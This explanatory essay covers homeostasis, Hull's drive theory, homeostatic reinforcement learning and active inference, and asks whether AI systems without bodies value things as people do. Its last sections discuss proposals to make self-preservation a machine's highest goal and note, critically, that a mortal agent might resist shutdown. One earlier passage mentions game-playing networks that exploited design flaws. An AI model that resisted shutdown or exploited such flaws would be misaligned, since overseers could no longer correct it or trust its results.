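# Bodily needs and human drives, and what learners without bodies lack

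## Needs, drives and rewards in bodies and in machines

Most people enjoy a doughnut, but hardly anyone enjoys a tenth in a row. The tenth has the same sugar and fat as the first, but the person eating it is no longer hungry. People's ratings of a sweet taste depend on how hungry they are, and Berridge (1991), in *Modulation of Taste Affect by Hunger, Caloric Satiety, and Sensory-Specific Satiety*, looked for the same pattern in the facial reactions of rats. By contrast, *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013) describes a program trained to play old video games. It received one unit of reward whenever its score went up, no matter how many units it had already received.

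Hunger, thirst and pain help keep a living body within the limits in which it can survive. This function may explain why human drives can be satisfied, compete with one another, and change in strength with the state of the body. If so, an AI system that learns from rewards but has no body to look after might come to value things differently, and with different limits. Researchers disagree about this.

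### How a body stays within its limits

In the 1850s, the French physiologist Claude Bernard proposed that an animal's body keeps the fluid around its cells stable while conditions outside change. He called this fluid the *milieu intérieur*, or internal environment. The American physiologist Walter Cannon later coined the word homeostasis, which his book *The Wisdom of the Body* (1932) made popular. Homeostasis means keeping an internal variable, such as temperature or blood sugar, within the range in which the organism can live. The variable's set point is the value around which the body regulates it, or the middle of the range. Set points can move, as when body temperature follows its daily cycle or a fever raises the temperature that the body defends.

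The usual mechanism is negative feedback, often illustrated with a thermostat, which compares room temperature with the setting on the dial. When the room is too cold, whatever the cause, the thermostat switches the heating on. The room warms, the difference shrinks, and the heating goes off again. The feedback is called "negative" because the response counteracts the error that triggered it. Shivering and sweating regulate blood temperature in the same way.

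A body cannot correct some errors from its own stores. An animal that has lost water has to drink, so its brain needs information about the body's condition. Sensing and representing the body's internal state is called interoception. For energy, *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability* (Keramati and Gutkin, 2014) describes how part of the hypothalamus, a structure at the base of the brain, responds to hormones whose blood levels reflect fat stores, carbohydrate supply, and hunger. Animals also act before any deficit appears (allostasis), for instance by shivering at a signal that cold is coming.

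### Hull's theory, and the trouble with saccharin

In 1943 the American psychologist Clark Hull based a general theory of motivation on this mechanism. For Hull, a need is a departure of the body from its set point. The need produces a drive, the drive pushes the animal to act, and whatever reduces the drive is a reward, so the animal tends to repeat what it just did. Food rewards a hungry rat because it reduces hunger. Drive theorists generally thought of drives as unpleasant, which makes reward a kind of relief. The theory dominated the psychology of motivation in the 1940s and 1950s, and part of its appeal was that it explained what makes something a reward. Keramati and Gutkin point out that without such an account, theories of learning are circular, because animals are said to seek reward and reward is defined as whatever animals seek.

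Saccharin was a serious problem for Hull's theory. It tastes sweet but has no calories, so a hungry rat that drinks it is still short of energy. Yet rats prefer it to water and will learn a task to get it. Hull's defenders could answer that the rats had learned to associate sweetness with food, but that association ought to fade when no calories follow. Valenstein and Weber's *Potentiation of Insulin Coma by Saccharin* summarises evidence that the preference lasted over repeated tests, and that very young rats chose saccharin over lactose, the sugar in their mothers' milk. *Responsiveness and Reliability of a Sipping Device to Measure Motivation*, a 2024 paper, cites another experiment in which hungry and well-fed rats pressed a bar for saccharin at similar rates, which is hard to explain if hunger supplies the motive.

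The objection assumes that saccharin is pure taste, but saccharin also affects the body, even though it does not feed it. In their own 1965 experiment, Valenstein and Weber gave rats a dose of insulin that would kill about half of untreated animals, and let them drink saccharin, water or glucose. Glucose protected them, but over nine tests, significantly more of the saccharin drinkers died than of the water drinkers. This hardly supports Hull, since a substance that makes insulin more dangerous is not obviously repairing anything. *Taste uncoupled from nutrition fails to sustain the reinforcing properties of food* (Beeler, McCutcheon and colleagues, 2012) adds that calories affect how well a sweet taste works as a reward. Taste alone was enough for the animals to form a preference, but it reinforced behaviour much less strongly without nutrition, and responding did not climb over time as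 it did for sucrose.

Keramati and Gutkin, who have revived Hull's theory in mathematical form, reply that the brain cannot wait for digestion, so it estimates from taste and smell how much a food will reduce the deficit, and saccharin makes that estimate too high. The preference for saccharin lasts so long that this explanation works only if the estimate resists correction, as an estimate fixed by evolution might well do.

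Saccharin was one of several problems for the idea that drives are unpleasant and reward is their reduction. *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* (Berridge, 2018) gives most weight to experiments of the 1960s with electrodes in the brains of rats. Rats would work to switch on a current that also made them start eating, drinking or mating. If the idea were right, a current that triggers a drive should be a punishment. Relieving a deficit was also a surprisingly poor reward on its own. In some studies, rats would not press a bar to pump nutrients straight into their stomachs unless a mouthful of saccharin came with the nutrients. Dogs that received a full day's calories through a vein went on eating their normal meals and became obese.

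Berridge concludes that hunger acts mainly by making food more attractive, and only secondarily by goading us to eat. This is a big change in the theory, but Berridge still agrees with Hull that the value of food depends on the state of the eater's body.

### How a program learns from reward

In reinforcement learning (RL), a learner finds out by trial and error which actions bring the most reward over time. In computing, RL mostly leaves the engineer to answer Hull's question of where reward comes from. Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin (2025) observe in *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* that in the standard theory the designer decides in advance which outcomes are good, and how good.

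At each moment the learner, or agent, is in some state, meaning the information it has about its situation. It takes an action, which changes the state, and receives a number called the reward. For the program of Mnih and colleagues, the state was the last four images on the screen, the actions were the moves the game allowed, and the reward was the change in score. During training the researchers set every gain to 1 and every loss to −1 so that the same learning procedure would suit seven games with very different scoring. They acknowledged a possible drawback, which was that the program could not distinguish a large gain from a small one.

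An action may pay off only thousands of steps later, so the agent has to aim at the total of future rewards. It normally discounts them, multiplying each reward by a factor γ (gamma), a number between 0 and 1, for every step of delay. The quantity to maximise from time *t* onwards is

$$R_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

With a discount factor γ of 0.99, a reward a hundred steps away counts for about 0.37 of its size. This discounting depends only on delay. It differs from satiation, the fall in an outcome's value as the need it serves is met, though the two are easy to confuse. Under discounting alone, the ten-thousandth reward counts in full when it arrives, regardless of how much the agent has already had.

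A policy is a rule that picks an action in each state. A value function estimates how much discounted reward will follow from a state, or from taking a given action in it. Mnih and colleagues trained a neural network to make the second kind of estimate. The network took in the screen images and put out one number for each available action. Training repeatedly went back over stored moves and compared the number for the action taken with a better-informed estimate, which was the reward received plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state. It then adjusted the network to narrow the gap. The policy was usually to take the action with the highest number, and occasionally a random one to keep learning about the alternatives. Given only the screen, the score and the list of moves, the program outperformed all earlier methods on six of the seven games and a human expert on three.

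Reward is a signal that arrives during training, while what the trained program comes to value is stored in its network. The network holds a value function and a policy, which keep working if the rewards stop. Values can also vary where the reward does not. Scoring a point always gives a reward of 1, but a program that has learned a game well will assign a low value to a position in which it is about to lose its last life. Nothing guarantees that the learned behaviour is what the designers intended. Mnih and colleagues mention earlier game-playing networks, produced by a method modelled on evolution, that exploited design flaws in several games. Reward and value differ in a similar way in animals. A light that regularly comes before food becomes attractive in itself, even though the food is the reward.

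This complicates the comparison with doughnuts. A fixed-reward learner is an agent whose reward for a given outcome depends on neither its internal state nor its past rewards. Such an agent does not get full, but it could still learn values that rise and fall with circumstances. Finding out how closely those values resemble human appetite requires observing the agent's behavior, not just reading its reward function.

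### What "disembodied" can mean

People call a system disembodied when it has no physical body, when it does not sense its own internal state, or when nothing is at stake in that state, often without saying which they mean. *Embodiment in multimodal large language models* (2025) separates the first two meanings. It defines external embodiment as acting in the physical world and internal embodiment as the lasting modelling of an agent's own internal state, and it finds that most AI systems lack internal embodiment.

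Having a body does not necessarily give a machine anything at stake. A factory robot may have a temperature sensor in every motor, but if a motor burns out, a technician replaces it and the robot keeps working. Software can have internal readings without any body. *Interoceptive machine framework* (2026) proposes that AI systems keep running estimates of their own condition, starting with basic ones such as energy, and use them as a primary reward signal. In *Continuous Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning for Self-Regulated Autonomous Agents*, Laurencon, Ségerie and colleagues (2021) built a simulated agent whose internal variables drift whenever it does nothing, and their model allows for the agent's death if a variable strays too far. People disagree about whether a simulated death puts anything at stake.

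An animal is vulnerable in a way that the factory robot mostly is not, because damage or depletion reduces its ability to repair the damage or replenish what it lacks. A badly dehydrated animal, for example, is worse at walking to water. Vulnerability comes in degrees, and a robot vacuum cleaner has a little of it because it must reach its charger on whatever charge remains. It is therefore useful to define a disembodied learner as an AI system that has no internal condition it must regulate to keep working, a definition that includes some robots.

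### Where the views divide

Whether such a learner would value things differently from a person depends on structure, satiation and tradeoffs. Structure is what the agent's motives are organised around. A body has many variables to keep within their ranges, while the game-playing program has a single total to increase. Satiation is whether a reward loses value as the agent gets more of it, as a tenth doughnut is worth less to a person than the first. Tradeoffs are how much of one thing the agent will give up for another, and whether that amount changes with its condition. A thirsty person will give up more for water, but for the program, equal gains in score were always worth the same.

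There are five main views of how far these features depend on having a body.

- Reward is the repair of a bodily deficit, and human drives can be satisfied because deficits can be repaired.
- Only an agent with a body that can fail has anything to care about, so a machine without vulnerability can at most imitate caring.
- Satiation and changing tradeoffs come from the shape of the reward function, which an engineer can write for software that has no body at all.
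- Bodily regulation is only one source of human drives, and others, such as curiosity, never depended on a deficit.
- Human motives may begin in bodily needs but outgrow them, and then persist after the need has gone.

Some of these views are compatible. Someone can think that reward in animals is the repair of deficits and also that a programmer can copy the arrangement, since the equations run on any computer. The views conflict most over a program with simulated thirst. If only the structure of the reward matters, the program already has everything important about thirst, but if caring requires a body that can fail, the program calculates a deficit without caring about it.

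## The view that reward is the repair of a bodily deficit

The most exact version of this view is Keramati and Gutkin's theory of homeostatic reinforcement learning. It uses the same learning procedures as ordinary reinforcement learning and changes only the source of the reward. A food pellet is worth the amount by which it reduces the animal's drive, rather than a value chosen by a designer, so the same pellet can be a large reward, a small one or a punishment.

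### Drive as a distance

Imagine a graph with one axis for every variable that the body regulates, such as glucose, temperature and the saltiness of the blood. The animal's condition at time *t* is a single point on this graph, $H_t$. The set points of all the variables together make another point, $H^*$. Drive measures how far apart the two points are:

$$D(H_t)=\left(\sum_{i=1}^{N}|h_i^*-h_{i,t}|^{\,n}\right)^{1/m}$$

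Drive is the *m*-th root of a sum over all *N* variables, in which each term is the distance of a variable $h_i$ from its set point $h_i^*$, raised to the power *n*. The theorist can choose *n* and *m*. If both are 2, drive is straight-line (Euclidean) distance. Keramati and Gutkin give *m* = *n* = 1 for this case, but that is a slip, since with both at 1 drive is the sum of the distances. Yoshida and colleagues give the right values in their 2025 review.

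An outcome such as a meal moves the body by some amount $K_t$. Its reward is the drive before it minus the drive after it:

$$r(H_t,K_t)=D(H_t)-D(H_t+K_t)$$

### Why seeking this reward keeps the body stable

An agent rewarded for reducing its drive gains nothing by starving itself to make the next meal more rewarding. Getting hungry raises the drive, which gives negative reward, and the loss from fasting equals the later gain from eating. If the agent discounts future reward, fasting leaves it worse off, because the loss comes first. Suppose a fast raises the drive from 0 to 16 and a feast on the next step brings it back to 0. With a discount factor of 0.9, the agent loses 16 from the fast and gains only 14.4 from the feast.

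Keramati and Gutkin prove the general result, which is that the policy that collects the most discounted reward is also the policy that keeps discounted deviation from the set point lowest. Write $D_t$ for the drive at step *t*, and suppose that the body reaches its set point after *w* steps, so that $D_w=0$. The total discounted reward is

$$(D_0-D_1)+\gamma(D_1-D_2)+\gamma^2(D_2-D_3)+\dots+\gamma^{w-1}(D_{w-1}-D_w)$$

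Every drive between the first and the last appears twice. For instance, $D_1$ appears as $-D_1$ in the first bracket and as $+\gamma D_1$ in the second, which leaves $-(1-\gamma)D_1$. Collecting all the terms in this way gives

$$\sum_{t=0}^{w-1}\gamma^t r_t \;=\; D_0-(1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{w-1}\gamma^t D_{t+1}$$

The sum on the right is the total discounted deviation. The agent cannot change $D_0$, the drive it started with, and $1-\gamma$ is positive whenever γ is below 1, so it can get more reward only by making that total smaller. A living body never comes to rest at its set point, but as long as the drive stays within some limit, discounting shrinks the leftover term to almost nothing over a long life.

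The equation also limits the agent's total reward. Deviations are never negative, so the total can never exceed the starting drive, and an agent already at its set point can get a total of zero at best. By contrast, the Atari program that Mnih and colleagues trained could always increase its total by scoring another point.

Without discounting, the proof fails. When γ is 1, all the drives in the middle cancel:

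$$(D_0-D_1)+(D_1-D_2)+\dots+(D_{w-1}-D_w)=D_0-D_w$$

Total reward now depends only on where the body starts and where it ends, so eating regularly is worth no more than nearly starving and then recovering. Keramati and Gutkin compare this to a hill walk in which height stands for drive, so each step down brings reward and each step up brings punishment. On any route from the drop-off point to the pickup point, the rewards and punishments add up to the difference in height between the two points. (Their paper makes this claim about the walker's summed height, but that sum does depend on the route, because an hour on the ridge adds more to it than an hour in the valley.) A walker who discounts future rewards and punishments will hurry down, stay in the valley as long as possible, and climb to the pickup point at the end.

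The journal *eLife* rejected the first version of the paper, accepted a later one after an appeal, and published the referees' reports on Keramati and Gutkin's work. One referee thought that the argument about discounting solved a problem that arises only because of the theory's own formalism. The algebra supports this, because the reward splits into two parts:

$$r_t=(D_t-\gamma D_{t+1})-(1-\gamma)D_{t+1}$$

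The part in brackets is reward shaping, a bonus for progress that can speed up learning without changing which policy is best, as Yoshida and colleagues mention. The other part, a small penalty for every step spent away from the set point, determines the best policy, and it disappears when γ is 1. If a designer instead penalized the agent for its deviation at each step, the agent would look after its body without discounting. In their reply, Keramati and Gutkin withdrew the claim to have the only explanation of why animals discount.

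A referee of the later version pointed out that the proof holds only within the theory, because the theory defines reward as drive reduction. That seems right insofar as the proof shows what a learner would do if it received this reward, but not whether animals' brains compute it.

Another objection was that an animal cannot learn by trial and error that overheating is bad, because a body that reaches 45°C does not recover. Keramati and Gutkin responded with a simulation. An agent with no prior knowledge started 30 units from its set point and moved one unit up or down at a time. It was punished for each step away from the set point, so it tended to turn back early, and in a million moves it never got more than 40 units away. Among 100,000 agents that made 1,500 moves each, the furthest any got was 61 units. This is reassuring about dangers that build gradually, like overheating, but less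 so about a poison that kills at the first dose, which gives the agent no smaller harms to learn from.

### How needs compete and lose their pull

The proof works for any drive function that is zero at the set point and positive everywhere else. The finer features of appetite depend on the exponents, and Keramati and Gutkin derive four of these features by requiring *n* > *m* > 1. With *n* = 4 and *m* = 2, for example, the drive is the square of the food deficit if food is the only need.

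| What happens | Other need | Drive before | Drive after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food deficit falls from 4 to 3 | none | 16 | 9 | 7 |
| Food deficit falls from 2 to 1 | none | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Food overshoots its set point by 1 | none | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Food deficit falls from 4 to 3 | thirst deficit of 4 | 22.6 | 18.4 | 4.3 |
| Food deficit falls from 2 to 1 | thirst deficit of 4 | 16.5 | 16.0 | 0.5 |
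| Thirst deficit falls from 4 to 3 | food deficit of 2 | 16.5 | 9.8 | 6.6 |

Deprivation raises the value of a meal, from 3 to 7 in the first two rows. An unmet need for something else lowers it, so the meal worth 7 falls to about 4.3 if the agent is as thirsty as it is hungry. When the agent is very thirsty and only slightly hungry, as in the last two rows, a drink is worth about fourteen times as much as a meal.

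Larger doses give more reward, but with diminishing returns. At a deficit of 4, one unit of food gives a reward of 7 and three units give 15. The agent avoids risk for the same reason. At a deficit of 2, a guaranteed unit of food gives a reward of 3, while a coin toss between two units and nothing gives either 4 or 0, an average of 2.

Having *n* greater than *m* makes each successive meal less rewarding, and having *m* greater than 1 makes the needs compete, so that thirst reduces the reward from food. With both exponents at 1, each unit of food would give a reward of exactly 1 until the agent was full, however hungry or thirsty it was. The agent would still stop eating at the set point, but its appetite would not decline as it approached that point.

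Animals fit this pattern fairly well. In experiments where each reward takes more lever presses than the last, rats keep pressing longer when the rewards are bigger or when the rats have eaten less. Animals short of calcium lose some of their appetite for phosphorus, and hunger suppresses sexual behaviour. But the exponents had to be chosen to fit these facts, so the facts are weak evidence for the theory.

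Overshooting the set point is a better test. Earlier models multiplied the size of an outcome by the level of deprivation, and Keramati and Gutkin show that their own reward is roughly equal to this when outcomes are small. For large outcomes, the models give different results. In the example, an agent with a food deficit of 1 gets a reward of 1 from one unit of food, 0 from two, and −3 from three. In a multiplying model, three units are always three times as rewarding as one. The theory also implies that if one outcome brings the body closer to its set point and another takes it further away, an animal that gets both should choose to have the helpful one first.

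Human choices fit the theory less well. At a deficit of 2, losing a unit of food gives the agent a reward of −5 and gaining one gives +3, so losses count for more than gains, as they generally do for people. But people will often gamble to avoid a sure loss, and this agent would not. Keramati and Gutkin say they cannot yet explain why people treat risky gains and risky losses differently.

Because the agent adds up future rewards, it can also accept a small deviation now to prevent a larger one later, something Hull's theory could not explain. Rats do this when they learn to warm themselves before an expected dose of alcohol cools them. Yoshida and colleagues give the example of fever, which raises the body's temperature above its usual value but helps clear an infection.

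### Taste as an estimate of repair

Keramati and Gutkin write their answer to the saccharin objection into the reward equation by replacing the true effect of a food, $K$, with an estimate based on taste and smell, $\hat K$:

$$r(H_t,\hat K_t)=D(H_t)-D(H_t+\hat K_t)$$

The body itself still changes by $K$. Reward therefore depends on what the animal tastes, and satiation on what reaches its body.

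Keramati and Gutkin test this against an experiment from the 1960s, in which thirsty birds learned to peck a green key for water. The experimenter then disconnected that key and offered a yellow one, which gave some birds water by mouth and others the same amount through a tube into the stomach. The birds that drank the water switched to the yellow key, pecked faster for a while, and slowed down as their thirst went away. The others never switched, although the water would have relieved their thirst just as well. When birds received water by both routes at once, the total amount determined when they stopped. Simulated agents behaved the same way, with $\hat K$ set to zero for water delivered through the tube.

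The dogs that kept eating while they received a full day's calories through a vein are harder for the theory to explain. If satiation depends only on what reaches the body, they should have stopped, as the birds did. A defender could say that the dogs' brains failed to register the calories, but would then have to explain which deliveries the brain registers.

In *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding*, Duriez, Bergerot and colleagues (2023) gave the estimate $\hat K$ an innate starting value and let experience correct it. Each time the simulated rat drinks, $\hat K$ moves part of the way towards the true $K$. Real animals seem to make some correction of this kind, since Yoshida and colleagues cite an experiment in which mice learned to prefer fluids that rehydrated them better. But correction makes the lasting preference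 for saccharin harder to explain, unless rats correct their estimate for sweetness very slowly or like the taste for its own sake.

Overeating raises the same problem. When *eLife*'s editors objected that obesity and drug-taking are hardly homeostatic, Keramati and Gutkin added a section on very palatable food, such as food loaded with fat, sugar or salt. They gave such food a bonus, $T$, on top of whatever it does for the drive:

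$$r(H_t,K_t)=D(H_t)-D(H_t+K_t)+T$$

Suppose the bonus is 4, each portion is one unit, and the drive is again the square of the deviation. The first portion beyond the set point raises the drive by 1 and the second raises it by 3. Both increases are smaller than the bonus, so the agent eats both portions. The third would raise the drive by 5, so the agent stops two units above its set point. In general, the bonus has the same effect as raising the set point by $T/2K$. In Keramati and Gutkin's simulations, agents that started equally deprived settled at the set point on normal food and above it on palatable food.

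This is a plausible description of overeating, but the bonus is a reward that repairs nothing. If palatable food works this way, some reward is not repair, and the view is false as a general claim. Keramati and Gutkin offer a second reading of the same equation, in which there is no bonus and the agent underestimates its energy level by $T/2K$. On that reading reward is still repair, though part of the deficit it repairs does not exist. Both readings predict exactly the same eating, so choosing between them would take evidence about what the brain represents.

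### Are the set points real?

A referee of Keramati and Gutkin's paper called the distance from the set point a "convenient fiction". A variable can hold steady without any target. A lake stays at roughly the same level because more water flows out as the level rises, and nothing in the lake represents a target level. Some researchers think body weight works this way, and they call the level at which it stabilizes a settling point. Keramati and Gutkin reply that one can always describe such a system by an energy function whose lowest point is the settling point, and that this function can serve as the drive.

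The reply does not go far enough. An energy function can also be written for the lake, but that does not make a return to its usual level rewarding. For the theory to be true of animals, their brains have to track something like the distance from the set point and learn from changes in it. The case for this is strongest for temperature. In their answer to the referees, Keramati and Gutkin point to heat-sensitive neurons in the hypothalamus that receive signals from the skin and help control how the body gains and loses heat. For many other variables, the set point is closer to an assumption.

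The shape of the drive function is also a worry, because if a theorist can choose *n*, *m* and the discount factor freely, a good match to the data may show only that the theorist chose well. One referee, who said he had devised the free energy principle (an idea of the neuroscientist Karl Friston), added that such arbitrary numbers undermine any claim to have shown which behaviour is best. Keramati and Gutkin answered that they had fitted the numbers to one part of each experiment and used them to predict the rest. For example, the values that matched how the thirsty birds learned also predicted when the birds stopped drinking. Keramati and Gutkin had to use different values for different experiments, which they attributed to differences between species.

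Later work by Duriez and colleagues tested the theory somewhat more rigorously. They fitted simulated rats to real rats' choices between salt solutions, then compared the simulated learning signals with dopamine release in real rats' brains. The comparison matters because a model can match an animal's choices without matching its brain activity. However, they still had to fit the set point, along with other parameters.

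Working out the drive function without looking at behaviour would be better still. In *Neurocomputational theories of homeostatic control*, Hulme, Morville and Gutkin (2019) discuss using the limits of survival as a constraint. According to Yoshida and colleagues, Hulme and colleagues argue that the drive function is compatible with curves showing how the chance of survival falls as conditions worsen. If drive had to follow such a curve, a researcher could measure the risk of dying at each level of dehydration and predict from it how hard a thirsty animal will work for water, with far less room to tune the drive function.

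### Predictions in place of rewards

Hulme and colleagues, one of whom helped to create the theory, acknowledge that it faces several challenges and suggest that active inference, a rival approach that does without reward, could avoid them. In *Active Inference, homeostatic regulation and adaptive behavioural control*, Pezzulo, Rigoli and Friston (2015) propose that a set point, such as a normal level of blood glucose, is a built-in prediction about the organism's own condition, which the organism acts to fulfil. When the body's signals do not match the prediction, the brain can either revise it or change the signals through an action such as eating.

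Blood glucose responds to a meal only after minutes or hours, so it is hard to control directly. Pezzulo and colleagues suggest that the brain learns a model in which a burger in the mouth predicts a full stomach and, later, more glucose in the blood. The animal can then control its eating, which it senses immediately, as a proxy for glucose. This serves much the same purpose as the taste estimate.

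The two approaches are more similar than they appear. In active inference, organisms act to keep surprise low, where surprise is a technical term for how improbable it is that an organism of this kind would be in a given state. Keramati and Gutkin propose that drive is surprise, so a state with high drive is one in which members of the species are rarely found. *Active inference* (2019), which compares the approach with reinforcement learning, calls the contrast "in one sense" a false distinction, because one can read a reward function as the logarithm of a preferred distribution of outcomes.

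Some differences remain. An agent that maximises reward heads for the best state and tries to stay there, while an agent that matches a distribution aims to be in each state about as often as the distribution specifies. Uncertainty about the body also matters more in active inference. Keramati and Gutkin's agent always knows its own condition exactly, an assumption they suggest relaxing in future work. *Two Routes to Interoceptive Prioritisation* (Grimbly, Kuske and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated forager that received only noisy signals of its hunger, thirst and oxygen. It survived longer on average either when it sensed its most urgent need more precisely or when it wanted the relevant resource more. Grimbly, Kuske and colleagues point out that a model can reproduce what an animal does without showing which mechanism the animal uses.

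The complaint about assumed set points largely applies to active inference too. Pezzulo and colleagues trace the most basic expectations to evolution, where Keramati and Gutkin would also look for the origin of set points and exponents. Under either account, researchers still have to find out what the body regulates and how strongly.

### Stretching the theory beyond the body

The original theory was limited to fixed set points and to rewards that have a regulatory system behind them, which left out novelty and the company of others. Laurencon, Bhargava and colleagues (2024) add in *Continuous Time Continuous Space Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning (CTCS-HRRL)* that the agent's internal state stayed still whenever the agent did nothing. They let it drift, so the agent has to keep regulating it. *Modeling the effects of motivation on choice and learning* extends the theory to how a brain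 adjusts learned values when the body's needs change.

Yoshida and colleagues require only that the drive function be lowest at the set point and rise with distance from it. The set point itself can move, which allows for allostasis. They also describe a version by other researchers in which each need has its own learner and the learners compete to choose the next action, which seems to help in complicated environments. Others have used the theory to model cocaine addiction, and have suggested that some of the loss of pleasure in depression comes from a distorted drive function.

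Yoshida and colleagues also discuss social needs and money. They cite a proposal that people's financial goals act as set points, so a person with a savings target is rewarded for getting closer to it, just as a hungry person is rewarded for eating. Some people may well save this way, which would explain why they ease off once they reach the target. But missing a savings target does not usually damage the saver's body. If one equation covers both hunger and savings, the equation alone does not tie human drives to keeping a body alive.

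## The view that caring requires a body that can fail

In the drive equation, a missed savings target and a shortage of oxygen are both distances from a set point. But a person without oxygen will die within minutes, while the saver is only disappointed. The neuroscientist Antonio Damasio holds that things have value because living beings can die. A low reward does not harm an agent, because the reward term is only a number.

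Damasio's *Natural Intelligence & the Logic of Consciousness* (2026) is about what he calls homeostatic feelings, such as hunger, thirst and pain. These feelings represent how well the body is managing to stay alive, and they make some facts matter more than others. When someone is suffocating, the brainstem detects the lack of oxygen, and finding air becomes more important than anything else. In a passage that Cooperman quotes in *Maybe Consciousness Is Not That Hard* (2026), Damasio writes that artificial minds have no life to worry about and "have nothing to lose."

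In Damasio's view, an agent that cares needs both a body that can fail and a way to track that body's state. Bacteria regulate themselves and can die, but they have no nervous system to represent the state of their bodies, so he thinks they sense things without feeling them. According to Cooperman, Damasio also holds that we could not act on homeostatic feelings unless they were conscious. That seems too strong as a claim about motivation, since bacteria swim towards food without feelings.

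In Nautilus' *Does Consciousness Require a Body?* (2026), an interviewer asked Damasio whether a robot body could make an AI vulnerable enough to become conscious. He said it could, but its consciousness would be unlike ours. Someone can unplug a robot or take an axe to it, but its on and off switches always work the same way, whereas a living body is born, grows and declines. He said engineers could program in a vulnerability to decay, though "nobody knows enough about robots."

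So Damasio's objection applies only to the machines we have now. He also overstates how constant robots are. Their batteries fade and their motors wear out, although this decline usually has little effect on a robot's goals.

### Emotion as prediction

Anil Seth, another neuroscientist, also ties feelings to keeping the body alive, but he emphasizes prediction more. SelfAwarePatterns' *Anil Seth’s theory of consciousness* (2021), a post on a philosophy blog, describes his view that emotions are perceptions that serve to control the body's essential variables. In 80,000 Hours' *Anil Seth on the predictive brain and how to study consciousness*, Seth remarks that he would not know he had a spleen. A brain needs to know how well the organs are being regulated, but it has little use for knowing where they are. Prediction helps because a brain that can foresee a change can act on it. *Active interoceptive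 inference and the emotional brain* (Seth and Friston, 2016) applies the active inference approach to emotion, describing predictions that control the reflexes regulating the body.

Damasio distinguishes emotions, which are bodily reactions such as a racing heart, from feelings, which are experiences of the body's state. In Seth's view, emotions are themselves perceptions, and a person perceives the brain's best guess about the body, which the brain makes in order to control the body.

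The psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett gives learning a larger role than either of them. *Exploring the autism and functional neurological disorder association* summarises her theory of constructed emotion as the view that emotions are conceptual constructions the brain uses to interpret the body. A pounding heart might be fear before an exam and excitement before a date, depending on which concept the brain applies. A language model could perhaps learn such concepts from text, but it would have no bodily signals to apply them to.

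A heating system that checks the weather forecast also predicts in order to control the temperature of the house. If it doesn't care about that temperature, machines must lack something besides prediction and control. Damasio's answer is that the heating system has nothing at stake.

### Building a machine that can be hurt

Man and Damasio (2019), in *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines*, propose giving machines a stake in their own survival. Researchers often define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals, and Man and Damasio ask whose goals these are. They argue that an intelligent agent in an unpredictable world should have its own highest goal, self-preservation. A machine that regulated its own condition might have a source of motivation and a way to evaluate its behaviour, which feelings provide for animals.

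They suggest building such machines from soft materials. *Self-Concern Across Scales* illustrates one advantage with a weight falling on a stretched rubber sheet. The sheet deforms where the weight lands, and the tension rises around it, so the change carries information about both the weight and the sheet's condition. A hard casing gives much less warning before it cracks. Man and Damasio cite work on an electronic skin that detects and locates damage, and on soft electronics that repair themselves.

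A soft body gives a robot more to sense, but if people repair it whenever it tears, the robot has no more at stake than a rigid robot does.

A machine that wants to survive could also be dangerous. SelfAwarePatterns' *Add feelings to AI to achieve general intelligence* (2019) objects that AI has seemed fairly safe because it has no survival instinct. Man and Damasio's answer, which the post quotes, is two rules for robots, "Feel good" and "Feel empathy". Their separate rule about empathy suggests that they did not expect a machine with feelings to care about others automatically.

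### From vulnerability to care for others

In later work, Damasio and other researchers try to close this gap. Christov-Moore, Reggente and colleagues (2023) argue that AI must be artificially vulnerable and empathic to avoid becoming sociopathic. Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues (2025), in *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care*, go further and try to derive care for others from vulnerability itself.

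They treat an agent as a set of sensors, a policy, and actuators, which turn its decisions into actions. An agent is *sensitive* to something in the world if that thing can change how its sensors, policy, or actuators work. Ordinary reinforcement learners are slightly sensitive, because rewards change their policies. But nothing that happens in an Atari game can blur the program's view of the screen.

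A terminal state is one that the agent cannot leave. An agent is *mortal* if it faces such states and nobody will reset it. Losing the last life in a video game does not count, because a new game begins. An agent's *vulnerability* is how much changes to its parts raise its chance of reaching a terminal state. For example, a robot whose camera dims as its battery runs down is sensitive to its charge. It is vulnerable because a dim camera makes the charger harder to find, and it is mortal if nobody will rescue it.

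The argument from here to care goes as follows.

1. A mortal agent that is to last has to stay away from terminal states. Over a long period, the best way to do this is to keep many options open, which Christov-Moore and colleagues call maximising empowerment.
2. Other agents can add to those options or take them away. Agents that pool resources and information can do things that none of them could do alone, so each has a reason to keep its partners able to act.
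3. The boundary between an agent and its surroundings is not fixed. An agent can come to treat whatever it reliably predicts and coordinates with as part of itself. If that includes a partner, the agent will look after the partner as it looks after itself.

The second step gives an agent a reason to preserve whatever it needs from others, which may be much less than their welfare. A dairy farmer depends on cows and keeps them fed and healthy, but also fences them in and sends them to slaughter when they stop giving enough milk. Christov-Moore and colleagues reply that restricting others is often a mistake in the long run, because it leaves everyone with fewer options. This is plausible for agents of similar power that need one another, but much less reassuring about an AI that could manage without us.

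The third step has a similar problem. If an agent extends its sense of self to whatever is reliable and easy to coordinate with, it would include an obedient servant more readily than a friend with plans of their own. It could also make its partners more predictable by controlling them.

Christov-Moore and colleagues also cite an experiment with simulated agents that each had to maintain homeostasis to survive. Agents did not help a partner when they could only observe its condition, but did when their own drive included the partner's deviation from its set points. The paper presents this as support for the idea that care comes from extending the self. But the agents already had needs of their own and showed no care until the experimenters wrote the partner's needs into the drive, which looks more like evidence that care has to be added. A better test would leave the partner's needs out of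 the drive, make each agent's survival depend on the other's, and give both ways to exploit each other as well as help.

Shared vulnerability has produced both selfishness and care among living things. In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, Heylighen (2026) argues that natural selection favours selfishness at the most basic level, so that organisms see others first as rivals and, in social species, often form dominance hierarchies. Evolution has also produced devoted parents and loyal friends. Damasio himself told Nautilus that being conscious of oneself and others makes it possible to behave well or badly, but does not determine which.

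Christov-Moore and colleagues acknowledge that an agent with a drive to persist might resist being shut down. They suggest that a powerful agent with no stake in the world could be even more dangerous, and that a mortal agent would learn to be wary of anything irreversible. But by their definitions, nothing is more irreversible than a terminal state, so this wariness would also give the agent a reason to resist a permanent shutdown.

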